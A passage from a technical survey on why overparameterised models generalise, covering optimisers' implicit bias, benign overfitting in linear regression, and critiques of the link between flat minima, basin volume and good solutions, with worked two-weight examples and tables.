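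Not every optimiser minimises a norm in this way. Gunasekar and colleagues found exceptions on examples nearly as small as the one here. Adding momentum to the weights themselves, instead of to their transformed copy, makes the end point depend on the amount of momentum when the entropic potential is used with the single input (1, 2) and label 1. Natural gradient descent, which approximates mirror descent when steps are small, ends at different exact fits for different learning rates. Steepest descent measures the length of each step in a chosen norm. With the ℓ4/3 norm, it does not reach the exact fit that is smallest in that norm, even as the steps shrink to zero.

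Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, cite results that in various regimes the popular optimiser Adam and its simpler relative SignSGD select the exact fit with the smallest ℓ∞ norm, meaning the fit whose largest absolute weight is smallest. SignSGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. In the example, it moves both weights equally, so if it starts from zero and takes shrinking steps, it ends at (0.67, 0.67).

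The table gives the test errors if the true weights are (2, 0), as assumed so far, and if they are (0, 1), which would have produced the same training example.

| Optimiser and start | Quantity minimised among exact fits | End point | Test error, truth (2, 0) | Test error, truth (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | Length | (0.4, 0.8) | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Gradient descent from (2, −1) | Distance from (2, −1) | (2.4, −0.2) | 0.2 | 7.2 |
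| Rescaled gradients from (0, 0) | θ₁²/4 + θ₂² | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| SignSGD from (0, 0) | Largest absolute weight | (0.67, 0.67) | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| Entropic mirror descent from (0.01, 0.01) | Roughly the ℓ1 norm | (0.10, 0.95) | 4.5 | 0.01 |

Each optimiser is biased towards some minima over others, but whether that bias helps depends on the true weights. The entropic method is the worst of the five if the true weights are (2, 0) and the best if they are (0, 1).

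### Maximum margin with logistic loss

With logistic loss and separable data, the weights grow for ever and turn towards the direction with the largest margin. More precisely, Soudry and colleagues proved that for any starting point and any sufficiently small learning rate, the weights after t steps are

θ(t) = θ̂ log t + ρ(t),

where θ̂ is the largest-margin vector, the shortest one with yᵢθ̂ᵀxᵢ ≥ 1 for every training example, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets.

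This happens because each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so after a while only the examples with the smallest margins, the support vectors, matter. The weights end up pointing along a sum of support vectors with nonnegative coefficients. For the two inputs used earlier, (1, 2) and (1, −1), both labelled +1, that sum is ⅓(1, 2) + ⅔(1, −1) = (1, 0), so gradient descent ends up using only the first feature, wherever it starts.

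With logistic loss, the effect of the starting point fades, though very slowly, whereas with squared loss it is permanent. If the only training input is (1, 2), labelled +1, and the weights start at (2, −1), their null-space part (2, −1) never changes, as before, but the part along (1, 2) keeps growing and eventually becomes much larger. When the training loss has fallen to one in a million, the weights still point 20 degrees away from (1, 2). To come within one degree, the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻¹²⁴. Soudry and colleagues show that, in general, the loss falls like 1/t, while the distance to the limiting direction typically falls only like 1/log t. They suggest this is why test performance can keep improving long after the training error has reached zero.

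Few people train that long, so the limit may not explain much in practice. Vardi's 2022 survey, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, reports a result by Shamir that partly addresses this doubt. He proved that far fewer steps already give a large enough margin on enough of the examples for standard theorems to bound the classifier's test error. The bias again depends on the optimiser. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, leads to the largest margin with length measured in the ℓ1 norm, and Soudry and colleagues note that Adam changes the bias too.

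### Kernel fits without a regulariser

Zhang and colleagues tested the minimum-norm solution on real images by solving XXᵀα = y directly, with no penalty on the weights. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the test error was 1.2% with no preprocessing. The matrix XXᵀ took 30 gigabytes of memory, but a workstation with 24 cores solved the system in under three minutes. Passing the images through Gabor wavelets, a fixed set of filters that respond to edges, lowered the error to 0.6%. Adding a regulariser did not improve either result.

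On CIFAR-10, a Gaussian kernel applied to the pixels had a test error of 46%. Using features from a convolutional network with 32,000 random, untrained filters reduced this to 17%, and adding an ℓ2 penalty on the weights reduced it to 15%. The trained networks in the random-label experiment had test errors between about 14% and 48% on the true labels when no regularisers were used. So linear models that fitted every training label did about as well as some trained networks, even though the loss did not favour one exact fit over another.

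The MNIST models generalised without a regulariser, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a linear model needs a suitable one to reach a good solution. Wu, Zhu and E had seen high-order polynomial kernels overfit five noisy points even with a penalty. Both experiments favoured small norms, so the difference must come from the features and the data.

Zhang and colleagues warned against reading too much into small norms. On MNIST, the minimum-norm solution had a norm of about 220 without preprocessing and 390 with wavelets, yet the wavelets halved the test error, so the model with the smaller norm was the worse one. However, the two norms come from different sets of features, and comparing them means little unless the features' scale is fixed. Doubling every feature halves the norm of the minimum-norm exact fit without changing its predictions. The norm determines which exact fit gradient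 descent reaches for given features, but it does not measure how well those features suit the task.

### Benign overfitting

A model that fits its training data exactly also fits the errors in the labels. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when the minimum-norm solution can do this and still predict almost as well as the best possible linear model.

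A simple case shows how it can happen. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples. Ten features have variance 1 and carry all the useful information, and another p = 100,000 features are pure clutter, each with the tiny variance ε = 0.0001. Now let one label be wrong by an amount ξ. The shortest change of weights that fits this error using the clutter is ξx/‖x‖², where x is the clutter part of that example and ‖x‖² is about pε. On a new input with clutter x′, this changes the prediction by

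ξ xᵀx′/(pε).

The dot product xᵀx′ sums 100,000 small terms of random sign, which mostly cancel, and the mean square of the whole expression is ξ²/p. If all n labels contain independent errors with variance σ², their total effect on a new prediction has a mean square of about σ²n/p, or 1% of the noise variance. The model therefore fits every error exactly, but the errors barely change its predictions on new inputs. The ten useful features also fit a little noise, which adds about σ² × 10/n, another 1%.

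The clutter can absorb signal in the same way. It adds approximately pε times the identity matrix to XXᵀ, which is the term that a ridge penalty (a penalty on the squared weights) of strength pε on the ten useful weights would add. A model's features can therefore regularise the fit even when the loss contains no penalty. Here pε is 10, which is small next to n = 1,000, so the useful weights come out only about 1% too small. With ε = 0.1, pε would be 10,000 and the fit would lose most of the signal.

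For the general result, let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix). For each k, Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks, which measure in different ways how many comparable directions are left after the first k:

rₖ = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)/λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)²/Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

If m equal variances remain, both are equal to m. Let k* be the first k for which rₖ is at least a constant times n. As long as k* is well below n, the harm done by label noise is, up to constant factors,

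σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

If k* is not well below n, the harm is at least a fixed fraction of σ². In the case above, k* is 10 and R_{k*} is 100,000, so the formula gives the same two terms of 1% each. Preserving the signal also requires r₀, the sum of all the variances divided by the largest, to be small compared with n.

The inputs should vary strongly in far fewer directions than there are training examples, and weakly in far more directions than there are examples. The weak directions should have roughly similar variances, and together they should not outweigh the signal. The two-weight example does not meet these conditions, because it has two equally strong directions and one training example. Its minimum-norm solution has an error of 3.2, only slightly better than the error of 4 from always predicting zero.

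If the variances form a fixed infinite sequence, benign overfitting requires them to decay at almost exactly one rate. For example, variances of the form λₖ = k^−α (log(k+1))^−β meet the condition only if α = 1 and β > 1. The condition is much easier to meet when the number of features is finite and grows faster than the number of examples, n. In that case, even if the original variances decay exponentially, adding a little independent noise to every feature makes overfitting benign, provided the noise's total variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

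Barzilai and Shamir extended the theory to other norms, and therefore to the minima that other optimisers find. Suppose there are n training examples, a few features carry the signal, and N others have equal variance s². For the Euclidean norm, they guarantee benign overfitting when s²N is much smaller than n and n is much smaller than N. For the ℓ∞ norm, the first condition becomes s²N² much smaller than n. With 1,000 examples and 100,000 of these other features, the guarantee requires s² to be far below 0.01 for the Euclidean norm and far below 0.0000001 for the ℓ∞ norm.

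Barzilai and Shamir prove that when the input entries are random signs times a constant, the excess error of the minimum-ℓ1 solution can grow like σ² log n, so more data can make it worse. Earlier positive results for this norm assumed Gaussian inputs, and the new proof shows that they depended on that assumption. In an illustration with 75 noisy points from a cosine curve and 2,000 features, the ℓ1 solution was clearly worse than the Euclidean and ℓ∞ solutions. Preferring sparse weights is therefore risky when the model must fit noisy labels exactly.

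### Whether linear models remove the mystery

Results like these support Wilson's view that the puzzle is hardly specific to neural networks. Besides benign overfitting, Wilson's main example is double descent, in which test error first falls as a model gains parameters, then rises as the model approaches an exact fit, then falls again. Wilson shows this for a network, ResNet-18, and for a linear model whose features are noisy copies of the label. With as many independent features as examples, a linear model has only one exact fit, which also fits the noise. With more features there are many exact fits, and the one with the smallest weight norm spreads the signal over many weights. According to Wilson, researchers described the effect as early as 1989.

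Wilson tracks this second descent using the effective dimensionality of the Hessian, Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), where the λᵢ are now the Hessian's eigenvalues and α is a constant. This sum roughly counts the large eigenvalues. It can help compare linear models with different features, but it cannot distinguish the good minima of one model from the bad, because a linear model's Hessian is the same at every exact fit.

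For a theory that does compare individual solutions, Wilson turns to a bound that dates back decades. Fix a probability P(h) for every possible predictor h before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

test loss ≤ training loss + Δ √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ)/(2n)],

where Δ is the range of the loss. Among predictors with equal training loss, the bound is lower for those that had a higher probability in advance. Wilson proposes giving high probability to predictors with short descriptions.

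Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, accept that gradient descent on a linear model chooses the global minimum with the smallest norm, but dispute that calling this choice "simple" explains why it works. Classical theory guarantees that a sufficiently limited class of models will have similar training and test errors, whatever the data distribution. They know of no comparable theorem for individual models with a small norm or a short description. The bound above holds for any P, but it is useful only if P favours predictors that fit the data, which is an assumption about the world.

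They add that simplicity of this kind depends on how one writes the model down. In the two-weight example, doubling the first feature changes the shortest exact fit from (0.4, 0.8) to the equivalent of (1, 0.5) on the original scale, and the training data give no reason to prefer either scale. Bartlett and colleagues' theorem concerns an individual solution, but it does not contradict them, because it replaces a general appeal to simplicity with an explicit condition on the variances of the data, which one can at least estimate.

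A linear model can fit its training data exactly and still predict well, so this does not require non-convexity. The reason may be different in a neural network, whose features change during training. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) describes harmless exact fitting in nonlinear models as much less well understood.

### What survives of the 2017 claim

Wu, Zhu and E were right that the squared loss of a linear model does not help an optimiser find the better exact fits. Their point is stronger than they stated it, because all the minima have equal basins, so good minima are not reached from more starting points than bad ones. The kernel experiments show that optimisers can still find solutions that generalise. Gradient descent from zero favours short weight vectors, which generalise well when the features are suitable.

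Their call for a regulariser is defensible only if "regulariser" means anything that can affect which exact fit training reaches, including the starting point, the update rule and the scale of the features. In that sense, every linear model with more weights than examples has a regulariser, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

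## The 2017 claim that networks keep good and bad minima in different valleys

Wu and colleagues end their appendix on the Hessian of a linear model by contrasting it with a deep network, where, they wrote, non-convexity makes it possible to separate good and bad solutions "into different valleys" that can be told apart by their training loss. In the main part of the paper, they argue that good minima lie in wide, flat valleys whose basins of attraction take up nearly all of weight space, and that bad minima lie in valleys so narrow that random starting weights almost never fall into them.

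They call a minimum good if, for instance, the network has more than 95% test accuracy on MNIST, and bad if the network does little better than guessing. They deliberately set aside differences of one or two percentage points, which Keskar and colleagues had tried to explain.

### Batch noise and starting weights

Wu and colleagues considered three possible reasons why training ends at good minima: the noise of small batches, the choice of starting weights, and the shape of the loss. To test the effect of noise, they trained three small convolutional networks on 10,000 MNIST images, using either the full gradient at every step or batches of 128. Over six runs, the smallest network, a cut-down LeNet with 3,781 parameters, averaged 97.75% test accuracy with full batches and 98.52% with small ones. The standard LeNet's accuracy hardly changed (97.85% and 97.87%), while that of a small "network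 in network" design rose from 96.89% to 98.41%. Batch noise therefore improved accuracy by at most about 1.5 points, far less than the gap between a good minimum and guessing.

The gap can be much larger on tasks harder than MNIST. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and got 95.70% validation accuracy with small batches but only 75.42% with full batches and the same settings. Much of this gap came from poor optimisation, since 300 passes through the data gave full-batch training only 300 steps, compared with 117,000 for small batches. With 3,000 steps and a gentler learning-rate schedule, full-batch training reached 87.36%. Limiting the length of the gradient raised this to 93.85%, and adding a penalty on large gradients and a higher learning rate raised it to 95.68%. So Wu and colleagues were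 right that batch noise is not necessary, although full-batch training needed an explicit regulariser to gain the last two percentage points.

They then varied the starting weights, with six runs for each combination and no regularisers. Training accuracy was at least 99.8% in every case.

| Distribution of starting weights | Test accuracy, LeNet on MNIST | Test accuracy, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
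| Normal, variance 2/(inputs per unit) | 99.00% | 84.48% |
| Normal, N(0, 0.1) | 99.13% | 84.56% |
| Uniform between 0 and 0.1 | 99.19% | 81.54% |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 98.99% | 79.06% |

The choice of scheme changed the result by up to 5.5 points on CIFAR-10, but no scheme led to a bad minimum. Wu and colleagues had ruled out the other two explanations, so they attributed the good minima to the landscape. They reasoned that if uniformly drawn random starts almost always lead to good minima, the bad basins must have almost no volume compared with the good ones.

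This claim goes further than the experiment supports. There is no uniform distribution over an unbounded weight space, and each of the four schemes samples weight vectors with independent entries from one particular region. The results show that good basins fill nearly all of these regions, but not how much of the rest of the space they fill.

Wu and colleagues also describe the bad basins as a set of measure zero, which cannot be literally true in general. If the gradients ∇f(xᵢ) are linearly independent at a bad minimum of a smooth network, then small gradient steps from any point close enough to it end at a nearby exact fit, which computes nearly the same function and is therefore also bad. A ball of starting points around the minimum thus leads to bad minima, so the bad basins have positive volume, though that volume may be tiny.

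### The Hessian of a two-layer network

For their theory, Wu and colleagues took the two-layer network f(x) = Σₖ aₖσ(bₖᵀx + cₖ), with K hidden units and squared loss. The general Hessian formula from the second section then becomes

H = (2/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + (2/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇²f(xᵢ).

They leave out the factors of 2, which doesn't affect what follows. The first sum is the gradient term. The second, the residual term, is zero at an exact fit and small nearby. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) bounds it by a multiple of the square root of the training loss.

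If sₖ(x) stands for the slope σ′(bₖᵀx + cₖ) of hidden unit k, the derivatives in the gradient term are

∂f/∂aₖ = σ(bₖᵀx + cₖ), ∂f/∂bₖ = aₖsₖ(x)x, ∂f/∂cₖ = aₖsₖ(x).

All of them depend on trained weights, so curvature could separate good minima from bad. Whether it does depends on how curvature relates to the function the network computes, which is the subject of the paper's theorem.

### A bound on complexity

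Wu and colleagues measure the complexity of a function by E‖∇ₓf‖², its average squared slope with respect to the input x. A curve that swings wildly has steep slopes and a high value. Let B be the matrix with columns b₁, …, b_K, and let ‖·‖_F be the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Let I_c be the K × K matrix with entries

I_c(k, l) = E[(∂f/∂cₖ)(∂f/∂c_l)].

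This is the part of the gradient term that belongs to the biases cₖ, averaged over all inputs instead of only the training inputs. Theorem 1 is then

2E‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ ‖B‖_F⁴ + ‖I_c‖_F².

The idea of the proof is that a small shift of the input affects a hidden unit in the same way as a small shift of its bias. In symbols, ∇ₓf = Σₖ aₖsₖ(x)bₖ = Σₖ (∂f/∂cₖ)bₖ. Squaring and averaging gives an exact formula,

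E‖∇ₓf‖² = Σₖ,ₗ bₖᵀb_l I_c(k, l).

Applying 2uv ≤ u² + v² to each product bₖᵀb_l · I_c(k, l) and summing over k and l shows that twice the sum of these products is at most Σ(bₖᵀb_l)² + ‖I_c‖_F². The first term is at most ‖B‖_F⁴.

Corollary 1 replaces I_c with something one can compute from the training loss:

2E‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ ‖H_c‖_F² + ‖B‖_F⁴ + 2C_σD√R + O(√(Var‖∇ₓf‖²/n)).

H_c is the block of the Hessian for the biases, C_σ is the largest absolute value of σ″, D is the largest value of |aₖ|‖bₖ‖² among the hidden units, and Var is the variance over inputs. The term with √R accounts for the residual part of the Hessian. It should also contain a factor of K, but this makes no difference at an exact fit, where the term is zero. The last term accounts for averaging over n training inputs instead of all inputs.

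When the network fits many training examples exactly, Wu and colleagues drop the last two terms. If the weights in B are also small, the network must then compute a simple function at a flat minimum.

### From flat to simple, and back

Wu and colleagues went further and concluded that low-complexity solutions lie in flat regions and high-complexity solutions in sharp ones. The claim about complex functions follows from the upper bound on complexity, since a complex function must have large curvature when B is small, but the claim about simple functions doesn't, because the bound places no upper limit on their curvature. Experiments in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) are consistent with this. Regularised networks often ended at sharper minima than unregularised ones and still generalised better.

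Even the step from flat to simple depends on the sampling term, which is not always safe to drop. An average over training inputs is a good estimate of the average over all inputs for a function chosen in advance, but training chose this function using those same inputs. The two-weight example, with its single training input (1, 2) and label 2, shows what can go wrong. Take σ(z) = max(0, z), the popular ReLU activation, and the network

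f(x) = 2 max(0, x₁) − 2 max(0, −x₁) + a max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The first two units add up to 2x₁, the correct answer when the true weights are (2, 0). The third is off at the training input, because 1 − 2 is negative, and it stays off if its weights change a little. So neither the training loss nor its curvature depends on a. But if the test features are Gaussian, the test error is a², which is 0 for a = 0 and 10,000 for a = 100. The training loss looks the same around these two minima, as it does around all minima of a linear model. The example is extreme, because with many varied training inputs, few units are off on all of them. Still, it shows that non-convexity does not guarantee that the training loss looks different around good and bad minima.

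A simpler function can still be wrong. The complexity of a linear function θᵀx is ‖θ‖², which is 4 for the true weights (2, 0) and 1 for the wrong solution (0, 1).

### Rescaling the layers

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, had already raised a more general objection to drawing conclusions from curvature. Because max(0, αz) = α max(0, z) for any positive α, one can multiply the first layer of a ReLU network by α and divide the second by α without changing any prediction. But this divides the curvature with respect to the first layer's weights by α² and multiplies the curvature with respect to the second layer's by α². Dinh and colleagues used this rescaling to prove that every minimum with a non-zero Hessian has arbitrarily sharp equivalents that compute the same function. In deeper networks, rescaling can often make many Hessian eigenvalues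 large at once. The box measure that Keskar and colleagues used has the same defect.

Measuring flatness by volume has the same problem. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined flatness by the size of the connected region around a minimum where the error stays roughly constant. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, Dinh and colleagues proved that this region has infinite volume around every minimum at which neither layer is zero. In the simplest case, when both layers have the same number of weights, rescaling maps a small box around the minimum to infinitely many separate boxes of the same volume. All of these boxes belong to the region, so its volume is infinite, and all such minima are equally flat by this measure.

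The smallest version of this uses one hidden unit with no activation function,

f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂),

trained on the same single example. The network computes a linear function with weights ab = (ab₁, ab₂), but its loss is non-convex. At any exact fit, b₁ + 2b₂ = 2/a, so the derivatives of f with respect to a, b₁ and b₂ are 2/a, a and 2a, and the sharpness is 2(4/a² + 5a²).

| Linear function ab | Test error, truth (2, 0) | Sharpness at a = 1 | Sharpness at a = 0.1 | Sharpness when a² = ‖b‖² |
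|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 18 | 800 | 24 |
| (0.4, 0.8) | 3.2 | 18 | 800 | 17.9 |
| (0, 1) | 5 | 18 | 800 | 18 |
| (−18, 10) | 500 | 18 | 800 | 206 |

Reducing a from 1 to 0.1 makes every solution about 44 times sharper without changing what it computes. At a fixed a, the perfect solution and the very bad one are equally sharp. Non-convexity allows curvature to differ between minima, but here the differences come from the scale of the layers, not the quality of the function.

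Wu and colleagues replied that this objection rarely matters in practice. They argued that networks start with small weights and stay close to zero during training, so the Hessian dominates the other terms of the bound. The last column of the table supports them. Under gradient descent with very small steps, a² − ‖b‖² never changes, because a · ∂f/∂a and bᵀ∂f/∂b are both equal to f. A network that starts close to zero therefore ends with a² ≈ ‖b‖². With the scale fixed this way, sharpness depends on the length of ab. The very bad solution (−18, 10) becomes by far the sharpest, but the wrong solution (0, 1) is still flatter than the perfect one.

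The paper also offers a more formal version of the reply, which doesn't work. It considers only weights for which ‖B‖_F⁴ + 2 max |aₖ|‖bₖ‖² is below a small constant. Rescaling can bring any ReLU network into this set, so the restriction excludes no function. Shrinking B further keeps the network inside the set while its curvature with respect to the biases grows without limit. So every function that depends on its input, however simple, has arbitrarily sharp versions in the set.

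The practical reply is that curvature is informative, but only for the minima that training reaches from small starting weights. If so, good generalization depends on the starting point as well as the landscape, and Wu and colleagues had meant to rule out the starting point as an explanation. Small weights can't be the whole explanation either, since their LeNet reached 98.99% accuracy from starting weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

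Another way out is to change the measure. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, take one layer, with weight vectors w₁, w₂, … for its units, and define

κ = Σₛ,ₜ wₛᵀwₜ Tr(Hₛₜ),

where Hₛₜ is the block of the Hessian for the weights of units s and t, and Tr is the sum of its diagonal entries. Rescaling the layers leaves κ unchanged, because the products of weights compensate for the change in curvature. The sum is close in form to the exact formula in the proof of Theorem 1, before the inequality separates the weights from the curvature. For a linear model with squared loss, κ is a constant times ‖θ‖², the familiar ridge penalty.

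Across 110 minima of a LeNet5 on CIFAR-10, κ correlated more strongly with the gap between training and test loss than the trace of the Hessian or the weight norm did. The theory behind κ assumes that labels stay the same close to each training example, as measured in the layer's features. Petzka and colleagues found that the correlation disappeared in synthetic data that violated this assumption.

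### From a flat valley to a large basin

The claim about basins needs one more step, from the curvature at a minimum to the volume of its basin. Wu and colleagues say that a large basin "often implies" a flat valley and vice versa, and they estimate the inverse of the volume by

V(k) = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ log λᵢ,

the sum of the logarithms of the k largest eigenvalues. If the loss were exactly quadratic, the region below a given loss would be an ellipsoid with a width proportional to 1/√λᵢ in each direction. Suppose 50 eigenvalues are each ten times larger at a bad minimum than at a good one. The ellipsoid is then smaller by a factor of 10²⁵. This is how moderate differences in curvature can lead to the claim that good basins are overwhelmingly larger.

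However, an ellipsoid around a minimum is not its basin. Wu, Du and colleagues (2021), a different group, object in *Understanding Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models in Solving Partial Differential Equations* that V(k) uses only the Hessian at the minimum, and that the loss may be smooth and convex only in a very small neighbourhood. A sharp pit at the bottom of a wide funnel has a large basin and a large V(k). *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (2017) illustrates the same point with three dynamical systems that are equally stable near their resting points but have basins of different sizes.

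In high dimensions, local estimates of a basin's volume can be far too small. Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with Tentacles*, studied a ring of 83 coupled oscillators, which can settle into many different stable patterns. From each pattern they moved outwards in random directions until they left its basin, and used the average distance to build a box around the pattern. All the boxes together covered no more than 10⁻³⁴ of the space of possible states. Nearly all of each basin's volume lay further out, in long tentacles that wind between those of the other basins. Local estimates also got the relative sizes wrong. Basin size shrinks with the number of twists q in the pattern like exp(−kq²), where k is a constant, but an earlier estimate from local distances had given exp(−4|q|).

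Zhang and Strogatz argue that such shapes should be common. If every basin fitted into a box of side ℓ in an n-dimensional space of side L, filling the space would take at least (L/ℓ)ⁿ basins, far more than most systems have. *The tentacles landscape* (2026) recounts that earlier simulations of tightly packed spheres found similar basins. None of these systems is a neural network, and a network's exact fits form continuous sets instead of isolated points. So the comparison doesn't refute Wu and colleagues, but it means that a flat minimum is weak evidence of a large basin. Work since 2017 has measured volumes more directly, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) found sharp minima that generalise well but occupy too little volume for training to find them.

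### Poisoned minima

The experiments on curvature required bad minima to examine, and ordinary training didn't produce any. Wu and colleagues therefore made them on purpose. They set aside part of the training data as an attack set, gave every example in it a wrong label, and minimised

R_train(θ) + γ R_attack(θ).

At the resulting poisoned minimum, the loss on the correctly labelled examples is close to zero, but the network has also learned many wrong answers. Changing γ and the size of the attack set produced minima of widely varying quality.

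They trained dozens of copies of the 3,781-parameter network on 512 images from either MNIST or SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They used the remaining training images for the attack. The network was small enough for them to compute its full Hessian. At a minimum with 92% test accuracy, most eigenvalues were close to zero, and a few were negative because training had stopped slightly short of the minimum. The poisoned minima had much larger leading eigenvalues than the good ones, although both had about 100% training accuracy.

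The larger test used ResNet-32, with about half a million parameters, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with the other 40,000 available for the attack. The full Hessian H was impractical to compute, so the test used an estimate of its squared Frobenius norm. The estimate was the average of ‖Hv‖² over 100 random Gaussian vectors v, since the expected value of ‖Hv‖² is exactly ‖H‖_F². Each Hv was approximated by comparing the gradients at θ + εv and θ − εv, with ε = 10⁻⁵. Again, test accuracy was lower where the curvature was larger.

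This is the best evidence in the paper, because it compares minima that differ greatly in quality, which earlier studies of flatness had not done. It has two weaknesses. First, Wu and colleagues matched the minima by training accuracy, at about 100%, rather than by exact loss. If they used the cross-entropy, as is usual for classifiers, curvature also depends on how confident the network is, and a network that has to fit contradictory labels on similar images is probably less confident. Second, poisoned minima are only one kind of bad minimum. Their sharpness may come from memorising thousands of wrong labels, in which case minima that are bad for other reasons, such as the ReLU network above with a = 100, need not be sharp.

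Wu and colleagues report that it is "almost impossible" to use V(k) to rank minima that generalise about equally well. They suspect that the Hessian gives only a rough estimate of the basin's volume, and they call for a better, non-local measure. So they can use curvature to tell a working network from a sabotaged one, but not to tell which of two working networks generalises better.

The measurements also do not show that the valleys are separate, because the curvature at two minima does not determine whether there is a ridge between them. Later studies of paths between minima tested for a ridge directly.

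### Bad minima from unlabelled data

Training would not normally find poisoned minima, since the attack set changes the loss. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) kept the same loss and changed only the starting weights. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random share of the pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network on these copies until it had memorised them, or as nearly as it could. Then they switched to the original images with the true labels and trained with plain SGD. They needed only the images to build the starting point, so it used no knowledge of the loss that training later minimised.

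They tried this with four network designs on four image data sets. In nearly every case, plain SGD again reached 100% training accuracy about as fast as from random weights, but test accuracy was up to 40 points lower, with the largest drop on CIFAR-100. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show what affected test accuracy. Augmentation here means training on randomly cropped and flipped images.

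| Training method | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With an ℓ2 penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters more than researchers had thought, because it makes good solutions easier to find as well as favouring them at the end of training. The penalty and the augmentation fit this explanation, since both change the loss. Momentum doesn't change the loss, yet by itself it removed almost the whole effect of the bad start. Damian and colleagues calculate that the usual amount of momentum makes the implicit bias of SGD with noisy labels ten times stronger, which suggests that how the optimiser moves can matter as much as the loss.

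The bad minima are about as close to a random start as the good ones. Liu and colleagues measured the distance between the weights before and after training, divided by the length of the final weight vector. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, plain SGD moved the weights 0.95 from a random start to a good minimum, but only 0.21 from the bad start to a bad one. That bad minimum was 0.88 from the original random weights. With all three additions, the distance from the bad start was 12.4. This mostly reflects shrinking weights, since a ratio that large requires the starting weight vector to be at least 11 times as long as the final one.

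These results are consistent with the observation that random starts lead to good minima. Bad starts come from long training runs, and the chance of drawing one at random may be negligible even though they are not far from random starts. In a space with millions of dimensions, a region can be close to every starting point and still take up almost none of the volume around each one.

They do contradict Wu and colleagues' further claim that the landscape leads training to good minima whatever the optimisation method. From the bad start, plain SGD and SGD with momentum ended 33 points apart. The noise of small batches also didn't push plain SGD out of the bad region, though it should have if bad minima were sharp and noise reliably drove training away from sharp minima. Damian and colleagues explain that noise can't do this from an exact fit, because every example's gradient is zero there and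 so small batches produce no noise.

Randomly flipping labels keeps the training noise from vanishing. Damian and colleagues started a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a bad minimum of this type, with 48% test accuracy, and continued training with each label flipped with probability 0.2. The network moved to flatter minima, and its test accuracy rose to within one percentage point of that of an ordinary small-batch run from random weights. Flatness and test accuracy improved together, as Wu and colleagues would have predicted, but only after a change to the training procedure.

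## How curvature varies across a network's minima, and how training responds (2018 onwards)

In the previous section, training with noisy labels moved the ResNet-18 from a bad minimum to flatter and better ones. This could not happen in a linear model, because its minima are all equally flat. A small change to the two-weight example gives it minima of different sharpness, which is enough to show how training responds to them.

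### The example as a diagonal network

Write each weight as a difference of two squares, βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and train u and v instead of β. The result is a diagonal linear network. Its prediction is still β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, and since any real number is a difference of two squares, it can compute exactly the same functions as the linear model. The training example is still (1, 2) with label 2. But the loss

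(u₁² − v₁² + 2(u₂² − v₂²) − 2)²

is no longer convex in the trained weights.

The derivatives of the prediction are 2xᵢuᵢ with respect to uᵢ and −2xᵢvᵢ with respect to vᵢ. At an exact fit to a single example, the Hessian of the squared loss is 2∇f∇fᵀ, which has one non-zero eigenvalue, 2‖∇f‖². The sharpness is therefore

8 Σᵢ xᵢ²(uᵢ² + vᵢ²).

Many choices of u and v give the same β. Since uᵢ² + vᵢ² is at least |uᵢ² − vᵢ²| = |βᵢ|, with equality when uᵢ or vᵢ is zero, the lowest sharpness with which the network can represent β is

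8 Σᵢ xᵢ²|βᵢ|.

| Weights β | Sharpness, linear model | Lowest sharpness, diagonal network | Test error, truth (2, 0) | Test error, truth (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 10 | 16 | 0 | 5 |
| (0.4, 0.8) | 10 | 28.8 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1) | 10 | 32 | 5 | 0 |
| (−18, 10) | 10 | 464 | 500 | 405 |

The data, predictors and training losses are the same as before, but the curvature now differs between solutions. The flattest exact fit is (2, 0). Producing the label 2 from feature i alone requires βᵢ = 2/xᵢ, which has a sharpness of 16|xᵢ|, so the flattest solution uses the feature with the smaller value in the training example. This solution is correct if the true weights are (2, 0), but it is the worst of the first three rows if they are (0, 1).

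The order of the solutions by sharpness also depends on the network's parameterization. In the previous section's network a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), with its two layers balanced, (2, 0) was the sharpest of the same three solutions.

### The largest sharpness at which gradient descent can settle

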